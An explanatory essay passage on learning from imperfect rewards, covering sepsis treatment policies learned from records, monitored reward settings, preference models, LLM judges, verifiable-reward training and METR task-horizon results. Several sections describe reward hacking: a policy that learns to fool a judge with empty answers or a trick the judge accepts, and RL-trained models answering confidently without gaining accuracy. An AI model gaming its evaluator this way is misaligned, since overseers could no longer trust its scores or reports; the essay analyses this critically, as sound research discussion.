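Real records are somewhat better than this, because a patient whose early care matches the policy is more likely to get matching care later. But as with the factory's logs, they still provide the least evidence where the new policy differs from the old one.

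One response is to keep the new policy close to the old one. *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) used conservative Q-learning, which lowers the estimated value of actions that rarely appear in the records. Another response is to fit a model that predicts the outcomes of actions nobody took. This requires fewer matching records, but the predictions may be wrong where there are no records to check them against.

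### Learning to treat sepsis from records

Researchers have repeatedly tried these methods on sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. In septic shock, blood pressure falls dangerously low, so doctors give fluids and vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. They have to adjust both for days.

The best-known attempt is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski and colleagues published in 2018. They sorted patients' conditions into 750 states, and every four hours the system chose from 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. It was rewarded when a patient survived and penalized when a patient died. The learned policy used less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors had. Death rates were lowest among patients whose actual doses had matched its recommendations.

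That result could arise simply because doctors depart furthest from common doses when a patient is unusually ill. In *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*, Gottesman and colleagues (2019) posed three questions for all such work. Did the system have every variable that influenced the doctors' decisions? How many records can be used to evaluate the new policy after the others have dropped out? Would the policy behave as intended with new patients?

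Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, took on a narrower decision. Doctors usually start with the vasopressor norepinephrine and may add a second one, vasopressin, if it isn't enough. Guidelines leave the timing vague. The team trained a policy on the records of 3,608 patients in California, divided into as many as 120 hourly steps. At each step the policy could start vasopressin or wait. The reward combined survival with blood pressure, norepinephrine dose, a blood test for lactate and a score for organ failure. They then compared the policy with what clinicians had done for 10,217 patients elsewhere:

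| | Clinicians | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients started on vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Median norepinephrine dose at the start (µg per kg per minute) | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Median hours since the onset of shock | 5 | 4 |

When care matched the rule, the adjusted odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). CHEST Physician's headline, *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in hospital mortality*, presented this association as cause and effect.

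The study was large and unusually thorough, and its own checks revealed its weaknesses. Clinicians and the rule both started vasopressin in 2,362 patients, but in the same hour for only 338 of them, or 14%. The link with survival was no longer statistically significant when the team used two-hour steps or gave every part of the reward equal weight.

They also calculated an E-value. This is the smallest association that an unrecorded factor would need, with both treatment and outcome, to explain a result away completely. For a risk ratio *R* above 1 it is

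*E* = *R* + √(*R*(*R* − 1))

Death was common among these patients, so the square root of the odds ratio is a fair approximation to the risk ratio. That gives 0.90, or 1.11 when inverted to exceed 1, and *E* = 1.46. By the same formula, a factor with an association of only about 1.27 would be enough to make the confidence interval include no effect.

Prompt antibiotics could be such a factor, since a team that gives vasopressin early may well give antibiotics early too. Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC'S of AI*, point out that the data did not record whether patients got the right antibiotics promptly or whether surgeons had dealt with the source of the infection. They also criticise the simple rules that the learned rule outperformed, such as waiting for a norepinephrine dose above 0.7, because few specialists would now wait that long.

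They also object to the reward itself. A death subtracted 20 points, while a reduction in norepinephrine added 1. The discount factor was 0.99 an hour, so the penalty for a death at the end of a 120-hour record counts for only about 6 points at the start, and seven early dose reductions would outweigh it. These numbers were a judgement about what matters, and nobody had measured whether they were right.

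### What a randomised trial added

Kalimouttou and colleagues called for randomised trials before anyone used the rule at the bedside. A related trial, VASSPR, was already under way at 13 Intermountain Health hospitals in Utah and Idaho. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic Trial* (Peltan, Groat and colleagues, 2025) describes its design. Each hospital alternated monthly between adding vasopressin when the dose of other vasopressors reached 0.1 and waiting until it reached 0.4. The starting policy was chosen at random. The analysis grouped patients by the policy in force when they entered the trial, whatever treatment they then got, so doctors' judgements about individual patients couldn't bias the comparison.

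In October 2026, Europa Press' *Sepsis* (2026) reported Intermountain's finding that giving the drug earlier did not improve survival. Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Septischer Schock* (2026) covered a randomised trial from Salt Lake City, evidently the same one, after the medical journal JAMA published it. The earlier start did not improve other outcomes either.

This is strong evidence against the simple reading that earlier is better, but weaker evidence against the learned rule, which the trial did not test. The middle half of the rule's starting doses ran from 0.08 to 0.45, so the rule would have started some patients as early as the trial's early arm and others later than its late arm. If it chose the right patients to start early and late, it could beat both fixed thresholds.

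The trial could also have missed a modest benefit. If an odds ratio of 0.81 applied to whole patients, it would lower a death rate of 33% by about 4.5 percentage points, to 28.5%. Peltan and colleagues planned for about 2,050 patients, which gave an 80% chance of detecting a fall of 5.4 points but only about a 60% chance of detecting one of 4.5. Enrolment lasted longer than the plan assumed, which would have raised these chances.

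A trial of this kind cannot identify which patients the treatment saved. The average effect would be zero if vasopressin timing made no difference to anybody, but also if an early start saved some patients and killed as many others. Researchers can compare subgroups, but smaller groups give less precise estimates, and researchers still cannot observe what would have happened to any one patient had treatment started at a different time.

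Studies of patient records continue to find striking associations. *Real-World Adherence to Vasopressin Use in Septic Shock* (de Nadal, 2026) studied 155 patients at a hospital whose protocol was to start vasopressin only once the norepinephrine dose reached 0.25. Death rates were 31% when doctors followed the protocol and 53% when they didn't. But patients who never needed that much norepinephrine, and so never got vasopressin, also counted as treated by the protocol. The study's figures imply that they made up about 63 of the 98 patients in the protocol group. A large gap remained after adjustment for recorded severity, though de Nadal rightly declines to call it causal. *When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients* (Rimawi, 2025) likewise attributes the higher death rates among patients who started vasopressin at high norepinephrine doses to how ill they already were, not to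 the exact timing.

Following patients forward in time doesn't solve this problem unless the intervention is also assigned at random. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, a review, presents a study of a sepsis alert called TREWS as rare prospective evidence. Mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on the alert within three hours than when they left it unaddressed. But clinicians chose which alerts to act on. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* summarises a trial of a different alert, for septic shock, that hospitals switched on in random order. The share of patients who met the main treatment measure was 39.0% in one group and 38.9% in the other.

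### Rewards that exist but go unseen

The watering robot faces a different problem, because each plant either needed water or didn't, and someone could have checked. POMDP theory usually assumes that the system observes its reward. A monitored Markov decision process drops that assumption and adds a second process, the monitor, which determines at each step whether the system observes the reward or gets no reading. The system's goal is still to collect as much true reward as possible, including any it never observes.

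Whether it can learn to do so depends on what the monitor can reveal. The problem is solvable if at least one policy is best under every reward function that fits the possible observations. Otherwise it is unsolvable, because the system can never find out whether its policy is the best one. In the extreme case, a hopeless problem, any policy might be the best, as happens when no reward is ever visible.

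Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026) tested this in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* with a simulated robot that looks after eight plants on a grid of 100 squares. The robot earns 1 point for watering a dry plant, loses 1 for watering a wet one, and loses 0.2 for spilling water on the floor. In their first experiment, the robot saw its reward only if it asked someone to watch, and it lost another 0.2 points each time it asked.

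A robot that counted every unseen reward as zero never stopped asking, because it valued watering a dry plant at 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 when someone was watching and at zero otherwise. A robot that ignored all the unseen steps kept asking whenever it watered. The successful method trained a separate network, a reward model, to predict the reward, using the steps on which the robot had seen it, and then used the predictions on every step. That robot soon stopped asking and came close to the best possible score.

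Next, Mohammedalamen and Bowling let the robot see rewards only in the left half of the room. The task is then formally unsolvable, because the robot's observations can't rule out a world in which plants on the right should stay dry. The reward model still applied what it had learned on the left to the right, and the robot watered plants properly on both sides. The model's prediction errors on the two sides were practically equal, with a ratio of 1.004.

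Then they put cacti in the right half, where watering one lost a point. The robot could see that the cacti looked different from the other plants, but it had never seen a penalty for watering one, and it watered them about as often as the others. From the rewards it could see, the robot could not tell that a generalization that had been right in the previous room was wrong in this one.

### Caution about unfamiliar cases

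As a remedy, Mohammedalamen and Bowling trained 500 reward models from different random starting points. Models that agree about familiar plants may disagree about strange ones. During training, the system repeatedly draws ten of the models and improves its policy against the most pessimistic one, a method they call 1-of-10. They tested it in a room with several new kinds of plant in the half without visible rewards:

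| | Waterings per episode with one reward model | Multiplied by, under 1-of-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar plants, rewards visible | 3.28 | 1.29 |
| Familiar plants, rewards not visible | 4.13 | 1.16 |
| The new kind that the robot watered most | 4.01 | 0.19 |

The cautious robot looked after familiar plants at least as well and mostly left the unfamiliar kind alone. The starting figure for the unfamiliar kind is very uncertain, with a confidence interval from 0.81 to 8.02, but the reduction is large.

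In this experiment, though, the robot could see the rewards for cacti as well as for ordinary plants. It had already learned that some plants shouldn't get water, so the 500 models could make different predictions about a strange plant. In the earlier room, it had only seen watering succeed on dry plants, and the models might all have predicted that cacti need water too. Caution can also do harm that the experiment did not measure, because a strange plant might be dying of thirst. And Mohammedalamen and Bowling assume that any reward the robot does see is accurate, which a cheap soil sensor would not guarantee.

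The method therefore suits tasks where unseen cases resemble seen ones. A cleaning robot that gets ratings in some rooms can reasonably use them in others. The method suits the vibrating pump less well if the plant has always stopped such pumps.

### When people want different things

Even when all outcomes are recorded, someone has to decide how to score them. VASSPR's most important measure after deaths was the number of days without dialysis, up to day 28, with death scored as −1. A patient who survives on dialysis throughout scores 0, one point more than a patient who dies. The planned analysis uses only the order of the scores, so the size of that gap doesn't affect it. But a learning system that maximised the average score would treat the difference between dying and surviving on dialysis as equal to one day without dialysis.

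A common way to avoid writing such numbers by hand is to infer them from people's choices. Liu and colleagues set out the standard model, named after Bradley, Terry and Luce. If two responses have hidden rewards *r*₁ and *r*₂, the probability that a person prefers the first is

Pr(1 preferred to 2) = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^−(*r*₁ − *r*₂))

A difference of 1 in reward means about 73% of choices go to the response with the higher reward, and a difference of 2 means about 88%. Training adjusts the rewards to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. These probabilities depend only on differences in reward, so adding 10 to every reward would not change them.

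Suppose 60 of 100 people in the shared office prefer 20°C and 40 prefer 23°C. The model fits this with a reward difference of ln(60/40), or about 0.41, in favour of 20°C. A controller that maximises the learned reward keeps the office at 20°C all year. It would do the same if the 60 hardly cared and the 40 were miserable, because choices between two options don't show how strongly different people feel. Asking 10,000 people would make the 60% estimate more precise, but the controller would still choose 20°C.

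Some versions of the model give each person a reliability factor that multiplies the reward difference. This makes sense when people disagree because some are careless or lack expertise, as they might about whether a weld is sound. In the office it would amount to treating the 40 as bad at judging temperature. Liu and colleagues argue that the hard part is choosing what to estimate: an average, a separate reward for each group or person, or a compromise that no group finds intolerable. Statistics can help with the estimate only after someone has made that choice.

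### Searching for the judge's mistakes

A learned reward will also be wrong in places, and optimization tends to favor the responses it overrates. Suppose the true quality of a model's responses varies with a standard deviation of 1, and the learned score adds an independent error of the same size, both normally distributed. On average, the highest-scoring of 100 responses will score about 3.5 above the mean, with half of that coming from quality and half from error. Choosing by score still improves quality a good deal, but only by half as much as it raises the score.

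The result is worse if a few responses have very large errors, because a thorough search will find them and quality may then hardly affect which response is chosen. As with the faulty arithmetic checkers, accuracy measured before training is also a poor guide, because the policy moves on to responses unlike any that people compared. Liu and colleagues cite outputs that are repetitive, too long or exaggerated in style, which reward models score highly and people dislike. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) tracked the effect by using one large reward model in place of human judges and training smaller ones on its judgments. As they optimized against a small model, its score kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell.

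The usual defences make the policy cautious, like the watering robot. Trainers penalize the policy for moving far from its starting point, average several reward models, or reduce the score by an amount that grows with its uncertainty. These methods limit both how far a policy can exploit an error and how far it can improve.

### Rubrics and model judges

Since about 2025, developers have increasingly replaced human comparisons with language models that judge answers, often using a rubric, which is a list of specific points to check. A rubric for a medical answer might include asking about other medicines and advising urgent care for certain symptoms. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal and colleagues trained a model this way on medical and scientific questions. Compared with training on a judge's single overall mark, the best version achieved relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench,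 a test made of medical conversations, and up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. The smaller gain may be the better evidence because GPQA-Diamond has an answer key. On HealthBench, another model checks answers against doctors' criteria, so part of the larger gain could come from skill at satisfying checklists.

Language models used as judges can accept answers that have no content. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao et al., 2025) describes a training run that collapsed because the policy learned to write only an opening phrase such as "Thought process:" and stop. The judge was supposed to compare each answer with the correct one, but it often accepted these phrases. Several leading models made the same mistake, sometimes accepting a lone colon. Adding empty answers like these, labelled as wrong, to a judge's training data removed most of the weakness.

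Developers who rely on judges reply that a judge doesn't have to be perfect. Brown (2026), head of applied research at Prime Intellect, argues mainly in the talk *Reinforcement Learning without Verifiable Rewards* that mistakes are easier to see afterwards. A judge that reads the whole record of an attempt knows how each step turned out, which the model did not know when it took the step. Judges can also use more computing time, and several can vote. Brown adds that a judge usually recognizes a trick that a person would recognize at once. Brown gave no measurements, and Prime Intellect sells tools for this kind of training, but the argument is sound, though limited. It also fits the theory that a checker with random errors still trains a model in the right direction if *J* is above zero.

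The difficulty, again, is that a policy can learn to cause some of the judge's errors. Suppose a judge accepts 95% of good answers, 5% of ordinary bad ones and every bad answer that uses a certain trick. If one bad answer in a hundred uses the trick at first, the judge accepts about 6% of bad answers and *J* is 0.89, which looks excellent. But an answer that uses the trick earns an average reward of 1, while a good answer earns 0.95, so training favours the trick. Once all the bad answers use it, *J* is −0.05.

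So a judge that is better than chance is good enough only if it stays better than chance on every kind of answer that training can reach, and nobody can list these in advance. Brown advises running small training experiments to see what tricks appear, keeping a collection of them for the judge to look out for, and referring the most important questions to a human expert. That should work when someone who looks at the result can tell that it is bad.

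### Decisions whose effects the judge never sees

Hindsight helps a judge less when the record doesn't show an action's effect. Suppose a hospital had asked a language model in late 2025 to grade plans for treating septic shock. A plan to start vasopressin early could have cited a study of more than 14,000 patients in a leading medical journal, and the judge would have had good reason to approve it. Seven judges might all have agreed, since they could all have read the same study. A trial then found no benefit from starting vasopressin early. More computing time would not have revealed this, because the answer depended on patients whom nobody had yet treated in a fair comparison.

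A judge can still use the written record of a decision to check whether the system looked up the patient's other conditions, noticed that a reading was implausible, gave a probability consistent with its evidence, or asked a doctor before doing something irreversible. In a factory, it could check whether the system tried to find the pump's service history. Training on the judge's scores should produce more careful decisions, but it can't correct a mistaken belief that the system and the judge share.

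To correct that belief, someone has to observe the outcomes of both actions, at least in similar cases. VASSPR is a useful model because it needed little beyond ordinary care. Both thresholds were within the range that doctors already used, the hospitals changed the standard order form each month, and most of the data came from routine records. An AI system that makes thousands of similar decisions could also vary its action in borderline cases, as the plant does when it tosses a coin for some of its pumps. A reward model could then extend the results to comparable cases, but the people affected would still have to decide how to value the outcomes.

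A rare decision, such as whether to shut down the only machine of its kind, doesn't come up often enough to randomise over thousands of cases, and there may be no similar cases to generalise from. A judge can grade the reasoning, and people can state which risks they would accept, but no available method gives a reward that reflects whether the decision was right.

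## The argument that methods from code and mathematics will not carry over

If nobody can find out whether stopping the pump was right, nobody can train a system on the answer. Some people draw a broader conclusion from difficulties like this one: the methods behind AI's success in code and mathematics will not work for decisions in the physical world. The full argument has four premises:

1. AI succeeded in code and mathematics because systems could attempt each problem many times and a computer could check the attempts.
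2. Physical decisions allow neither repeated attempts nor reliable checks.
3. No substitute, such as a simulator, makes up for this.
4. Skill that a system gains on checkable tasks does not transfer to other tasks.

The conclusion depends on all four premises. If AI's success had some other cause, the lack of checks might not matter much. If engineers can check many physical decisions, or let a system practise them in a simulator, the methods should work there too. If skill transfers between fields, a system could practise on mathematics and then make better decisions about pumps.

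Several people have each made part of this argument. Wei, who proposed the verifier's law, expects "a jagged edge of intelligence", with AI much better at checkable tasks than at others. But Wei also thinks people can make tasks easier to check, which counts against the claim that nothing can replace the missing checks. Amodei's bad case, in which much but not all of the skill transfers, is a mild version of the claim that skill will not transfer. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, criticises forecasts that extrapolate from benchmarks, because benchmarks favour tasks that a computer can score and real work is messier.

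The argument is easier to defend as a claim about how fast AI will improve at physical decisions than as a prediction that it will stay bad at them. The claim about speed is that AI will improve only about as fast as people can collect real outcomes, however many computers they buy.

### What each method needs

AI systems have several ways to turn extra computing into better answers, and these make different demands on the task.

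The simplest method is to make many attempts and keep one that passes a check. Wei describes Google's AlphaEvolve as a clever form of guess-and-check. A typical problem is to find the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of a fixed size. A computer can measure any proposed arrangement, and a bad one does no harm. Wei points out that such a system doesn't need to generalize, because its users only want the answer to that one problem.

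Suppose a system has a 10% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of 50 attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.9⁵⁰ = 99.5%

and a perfect verifier will pick it out. If the first act is final, as when a surgeon makes a cut, the figure is 10%.

Now suppose the verifier accepts every right answer but also 5% of wrong ones. If 100 of 1,000 attempts are right, it accepts those 100 and 45 of the wrong ones, so only 69% of the answers it accepts are right. Making more attempts doesn't raise this figure, because it adds right and wrong answers in the same proportion. On a harder problem, where only 1% of attempts succeed, 17% of the answers it accepts would be right.

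The calculation assumes that attempts are independent, which is optimistic. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gives results for OpenAI's GPT-5 on software tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours. The model succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If a 10% success rate means that a system always solves one problem in ten and never solves the other nine, 50 attempts are no better than one.

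Majority voting means making several attempts and choosing the most common answer. It doesn't need a verifier, but the right answer has to come up more often than any wrong one. If a system picks the better of two actions 60% of the time, the majority of 51 independent attempts will be right about 93% of the time, but if it does so only 40% of the time, the majority will be wrong about 93% of the time. A maintenance system could vote on whether to stop a pump, because it can think the question through 51 times before the plant acts. Voting would remove occasional slips in reasoning, but all 51 attempts would lack the pump's service record, so they would tend to make the same mistake.

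Group comparison, the basis of GRPO, needs several scored attempts from one starting point, and the plant gets only one attempt at each decision.

Search with backtracking means trying a step, checking where it leads and going back if it fails. A program looking for a proof can abandon a bad step without having changed the theorem. Suppose a task has ten steps and each succeeds 90% of the time. A system that can't go back will finish about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). If it notices every failed step and can retry it once, each step succeeds 99% of the time and the whole task about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰). A robot that drops a block can usually pick it up and try again, but one that drills a hole in the wrong place in a panel can't undo it. The robot could search through plans before drilling, but only in a model of the panel, so the result would depend on the model's accuracy.

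Long reasoning demands the least, and a system can use it for physical decisions too, within the limits that the covered coin illustrated.

A system that gets only one chance to act on a pump can still reason at length and take a vote among several candidate answers. It cannot select the best of several attempts, compare attempts as a group or backtrack, unless it can use a model of the pump instead.

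### How much practice on checkable problems adds

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's score on contest problems rose fivefold during RLVR, so practice on checkable problems has a large effect. Epoch AI, a research group, found that recent progress had accelerated on three measures of AI ability, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It notes that companies targeted these fields, where computers can check answers automatically, and cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to verify.

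But a model has already learned from an enormous amount of text before RLVR begins, and researchers disagree about how much ability RLVR adds. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reviews the evidence on both sides.

Sceptics think RLVR mostly makes a model better at choosing among solutions it could already produce. They compare models by pass@*k*, which counts a problem as solved if any of *k* attempts is right. Suppose a model solves a problem on 5% of attempts before training and 60% afterwards. The trained model is 55 points ahead with one attempt each, but with 100 attempts each the untrained model solves the problem 99.4% of the time and the gap almost disappears. Studies that gave both models the same number of attempts often found that the gap shrank this way. Some also found that the trained model's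 answers became less varied, and theoretical work suggests that training removes more possible solutions than it adds.

Other researchers have found gains that seem hard to explain in this way. In one project, much longer training produced solutions that researchers could not get by sampling the original model, and the gains were largest where that model was weakest. In another, extra rewards for correct but unlikely solutions widened the range of theorems a model could prove. Tu and colleagues conclude that the result depends on how long the training lasts, what it rewards and what the model learned beforehand.

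They also show that many published scores are unreliable. They re-tested several trained models on the 2024 mathematics contest, averaging 32 attempts per question. One small model, Open-RS3, fell from a reported 46.7% to 30.9%, and another, STILL-3, fell from 39.3% to 31.5%, while the larger DAPO-Qwen-32B rose from 50.0% to 51.6%. These comparisons are only between each trained model's published and re-tested scores, so they don't show that training failed to improve the models.

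Memorization is a further problem. Tu and colleagues gave the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 80% of each problem in MATH-500, an older test, and it completed the problem and gave the right answer 58% of the time. It never did so on the 2025 contest. The model had probably seen many of the older problems during training, so a high score on them is weak evidence of reasoning.

If much of a model's ability comes from reading, that ability did not depend on anyone grading its attempts, and the text it read covers pumps and septic shock as well as algebra. Checkable practice would then explain at most part of AI's success. However, when a plant gets only one attempt at a decision, a model that finds the right answer one time in twenty is almost useless. RLVR uses a verifier to raise that success rate, say from 5% to 60%. Even if RLVR added no new ability, a field without verifiers would still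 lack the usual way of making existing ability reliable.

Training of this kind can also make a model less willing to admit ignorance. Tu and colleagues counted how many factual questions each model left unanswered, and measured accuracy on the questions that all the models in a family had attempted:

| Model | Questions left unanswered | Accuracy on shared questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 2,492 | 17.4% |
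| Same family, after imitating worked reasoning | 76 | 17.5% |
| Same family, after reinforcement learning | 63 | 17.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 480 | 27.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1, after reinforcement learning | 81 | 34.6% |

After training with verifiable rewards, the Qwen models began to answer nearly every question without becoming more accurate. DeepSeek-R1 also answered more questions, but it became more accurate and its stated confidence matched its results better, so this training does not always cause overconfidence. Imitation reduced unanswered questions almost as much, so verifiable rewards are not the only cause of that drop. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, but a maintenance system trained like the Qwen models might still make a confident decision about a pump when it should have requested the service record.

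### Software that passes its tests

The argument also relies on a contrast between software, which a computer can check, and the physical world. But software that passes its tests is often still unusable.

In March 2026, METR (2026) reported an experiment with SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which AI systems fix real problems in open-source software and automatic tests check the fixes. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 AI fixes and, for comparison, 47 human fixes that the projects had already accepted. They did not know whether a person or an AI had written each fix. They accepted only 68% of the human fixes, so METR expressed every AI score as a percentage of that figure.

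Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI fixes that passed the tests. The models' success rates were 24 percentage points lower on average when maintainers judged the fixes than when the tests did. Some of the rejected code was merely untidy or ignored the project's conventions, but some broke other parts of the program or did not solve the original problem.

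METR doesn't regard this as a fundamental limit. The AI systems had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer usually revises a fix after a review. METR also thinks better instructions could solve many of the problems. The newest model in the experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from 2025. Still, the result shows that the automated check covered only part of what the maintainers wanted. The maintainers also rejected nearly a third of the fixes that their own projects had accepted, so expert judgments are noisy as well.

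Automatic tests can also reject good work. OpenAI found that tests in such benchmarks are sometimes too strict because a programmer wrote them to check one particular change, so other valid solutions may fail them.

### Messy tasks

METR has measured the effect of such complications more generally. Its main measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in human expert time, that an AI system completes with a given probability, usually 50%. A system with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours.

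*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the METR paper that introduced the time horizon, rated its software and research tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, including limited resources, irreversible mistakes and difficulty in telling whether an attempt has succeeded. These factors varied among tasks done on a computer, although people who doubt that AI's methods will carry over often treat them as features of the physical world. The AI systems did much worse on the messier tasks, but METR found a similar, though noisier, rate of improvement when it analysed messy and tidy tasks separately.

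*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's latest results, published on November 20, 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best systems, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling every 3.6 months.

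The new tests also include tasks that require judgement and can't be checked automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two. In one, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. In the other, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. But newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were rated "borderline above the bar" on test design, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both tasks are done entirely on a computer, so the physical world can't be the reason they are hard.

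AI companies' records of their own work show a similar gap. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) summarises figures from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Without help, AI agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model).

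Naam compared such records with an extrapolation of METR's measure to September 2026. The extrapolation gave a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% reliability, while the central estimates for the companies' own work were about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, which are 133 and 177 times shorter. The exact ratios are uncertain, because 26.7 hours is an extrapolation and METR warned that its older set of tasks gave unreliable results above 16 hours. Some of the companies' tasks may also have been impossible for anyone. But the gap is real, since OpenAI reports that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks.

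Time horizons are imprecise even on tasks that suit them. METR estimated a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that uncertainty about human completion times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way but changed the doubling time by less than 10%. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

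### Different rates in different fields

In July 2025, METR compared fields by estimating time horizons from existing benchmarks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives these results:

| Field | Time horizon in mid-2025 | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics contests and science questions | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2–6 months |
| Using websites and programs through a screen | 40 to 100 times shorter | About the same |
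| Tesla's self-driving software | Not comparable, because METR used a different method | About 20 months |

Computer use was about two years behind, although a program can reset a website and check whether an order went through. In OSWorld, one of these benchmarks, 75% of the failures examined involved inaccurate mouse clicks. A task that is easy to check can therefore still be hard because of the perception and control it requires, a difficulty that computer use shares with robotics.

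Driving was the only physical task in the comparison, and it improved most slowly. With a doubling time of 20 months, a tenfold improvement takes five and a half years, compared with 13 months when the doubling time is four months. This supports the argument, but only weakly, because the evidence comes from one company's product. It also doesn't show that a lack of checks was the cause, since the car can record when a person has to take over from the driving system. But these failures become rarer as the system improves, so each new one takes more driving to find, and some of them are dangerous.

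METR adds that it could find few fields with short horizons to study, and that nearly all benchmarks are cheap to run and score, which makes them easy to target with reinforcement learning. The comparison therefore can't show how AI is progressing in work that has no benchmark.

### Where the dividing line runs

Some physical results are easier to check than a software fix. If a robot has to put a block in a bowl, a camera can confirm within a second that the block is there. A failed attempt usually does no harm, and a person or the robot can put the block back on the table. The task has most of the properties on Wei's list, although each robot can make only one attempt at a time.

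Laboratory assays are another example. To find a compound that blocks an enzyme, a laboratory can put a different compound in each of several hundred small wells, add the enzyme and measure how much the reaction slows. The result may take hours instead of seconds, but it is a number, the wells run in parallel, and a failure wastes only a little material. The gene experiments that Bereket and Leskovec used for training could be checked in a similar way. An assay doesn't measure whether the compound will help a patient, so the same drug project moves from an easily checked question to one that takes years and a randomised trial to answer.

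The useful division is therefore between tasks that people can repeat and check and tasks that they can't, and both occur in digital and physical work:

| Task | Harmless retries from the same start | Quick and accurate check |
|---|---|---|
| Contest mathematics | Yes | Yes |
| Fixing shared software | Yes | Partly |
| Choosing a research direction | Seldom | No |
| Putting a block in a bowl | Yes | Yes |
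| Screening compounds in an assay | Yes, with fresh samples | Yes, for the reaction itself |
| Driving in traffic | No | Partly |
| Deciding whether to stop a worn pump | No | No |

Physical tasks meet these conditions less often, because machines wear out, materials cost money and injuries can be permanent. The claim that physical decisions lack repeated attempts and reliable checks is usually true, but not always, and even a single job can include some tasks that meet the conditions and some that don't. A maintenance robot could practise removing a bearing a thousand times on a spare pump, with a sensor to confirm each success. It can't use the same method to practise deciding whether the bearing should come out this week.

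## Practice in simulation and on real machines

A maintenance robot practising on a spare pump might remove the bearing a hundred times a day, and somebody would have to refit it each time. A simulator puts the bearing back instantly, and a computer can run thousands of simulated pumps at once. Simulation can therefore provide the quick, repeatable practice that is hard to get on real machines, if the skills learned there transfer. They often work less well on the real machine than in the simulator, a loss of performance that engineers call the sim-to-real gap.

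### How robots learn to walk in a simulator

Walking robots have gained a great deal from simulation. Kumar, in *Advancing Robot Intelligence with Reinforcement Learning*, describes a method for legged robots called Rapid Motor Adaptation. Its main steps are typical of simulation training:

1. Engineers write a physics model, a program that computes how the robot's body moves when its motors turn and its feet touch the ground.
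2. They write the reward as a formula. The robot earns points for moving forward and loses them for wasted energy, hard footfalls and movements that would damage the hardware. The simulator has exact values for all of these, so nobody has to judge the attempts.
3. A computer runs many simulated robots in parallel and puts any robot that falls back on its feet.
4. Each simulated robot gets different random values for its mass, centre of mass, motor strength, ground friction and terrain height. This is known as domain randomisation.
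5. Reinforcement learning makes the movements that earned more than expected more probable.
6. The engineers copy the finished policy to the real robot.

A computer that simulates 4,000 robots at normal speed produces more than five months of practice every hour. Lee (2026) reports in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities* that the company Figure collected "years worth of simulated demonstrations in a few hours", and that its real robot then walked without any adjustment.

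Randomisation works because the engineers don't need to know which floor the robot will walk on, as long as their range of values includes it. They varied friction but not oil, and the real robot still walked over an oily surface with plastic wrapped round its feet.

A policy that can't tell one floor from another has to walk cautiously on all of them. In Kumar's method, the policy therefore gets a summary of the true friction, mass and so on during training. A real robot can't measure these, so a second network learns to estimate the summary from the last 50 sensor readings and commands, which cover half a second. If a leg moves further than the command should have moved it, the floor is probably slippery. The estimate is a rough belief state. Copying a better-informed teacher works here, unlike in the tiger problem, because half a second of walking reveals most of what the teacher knew.

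Practice can't make up for a missing sensor, though. In a comparison Kumar presents, a policy with a camera got about 18 times as far across stepping stones as one without.

### Why handling objects is harder

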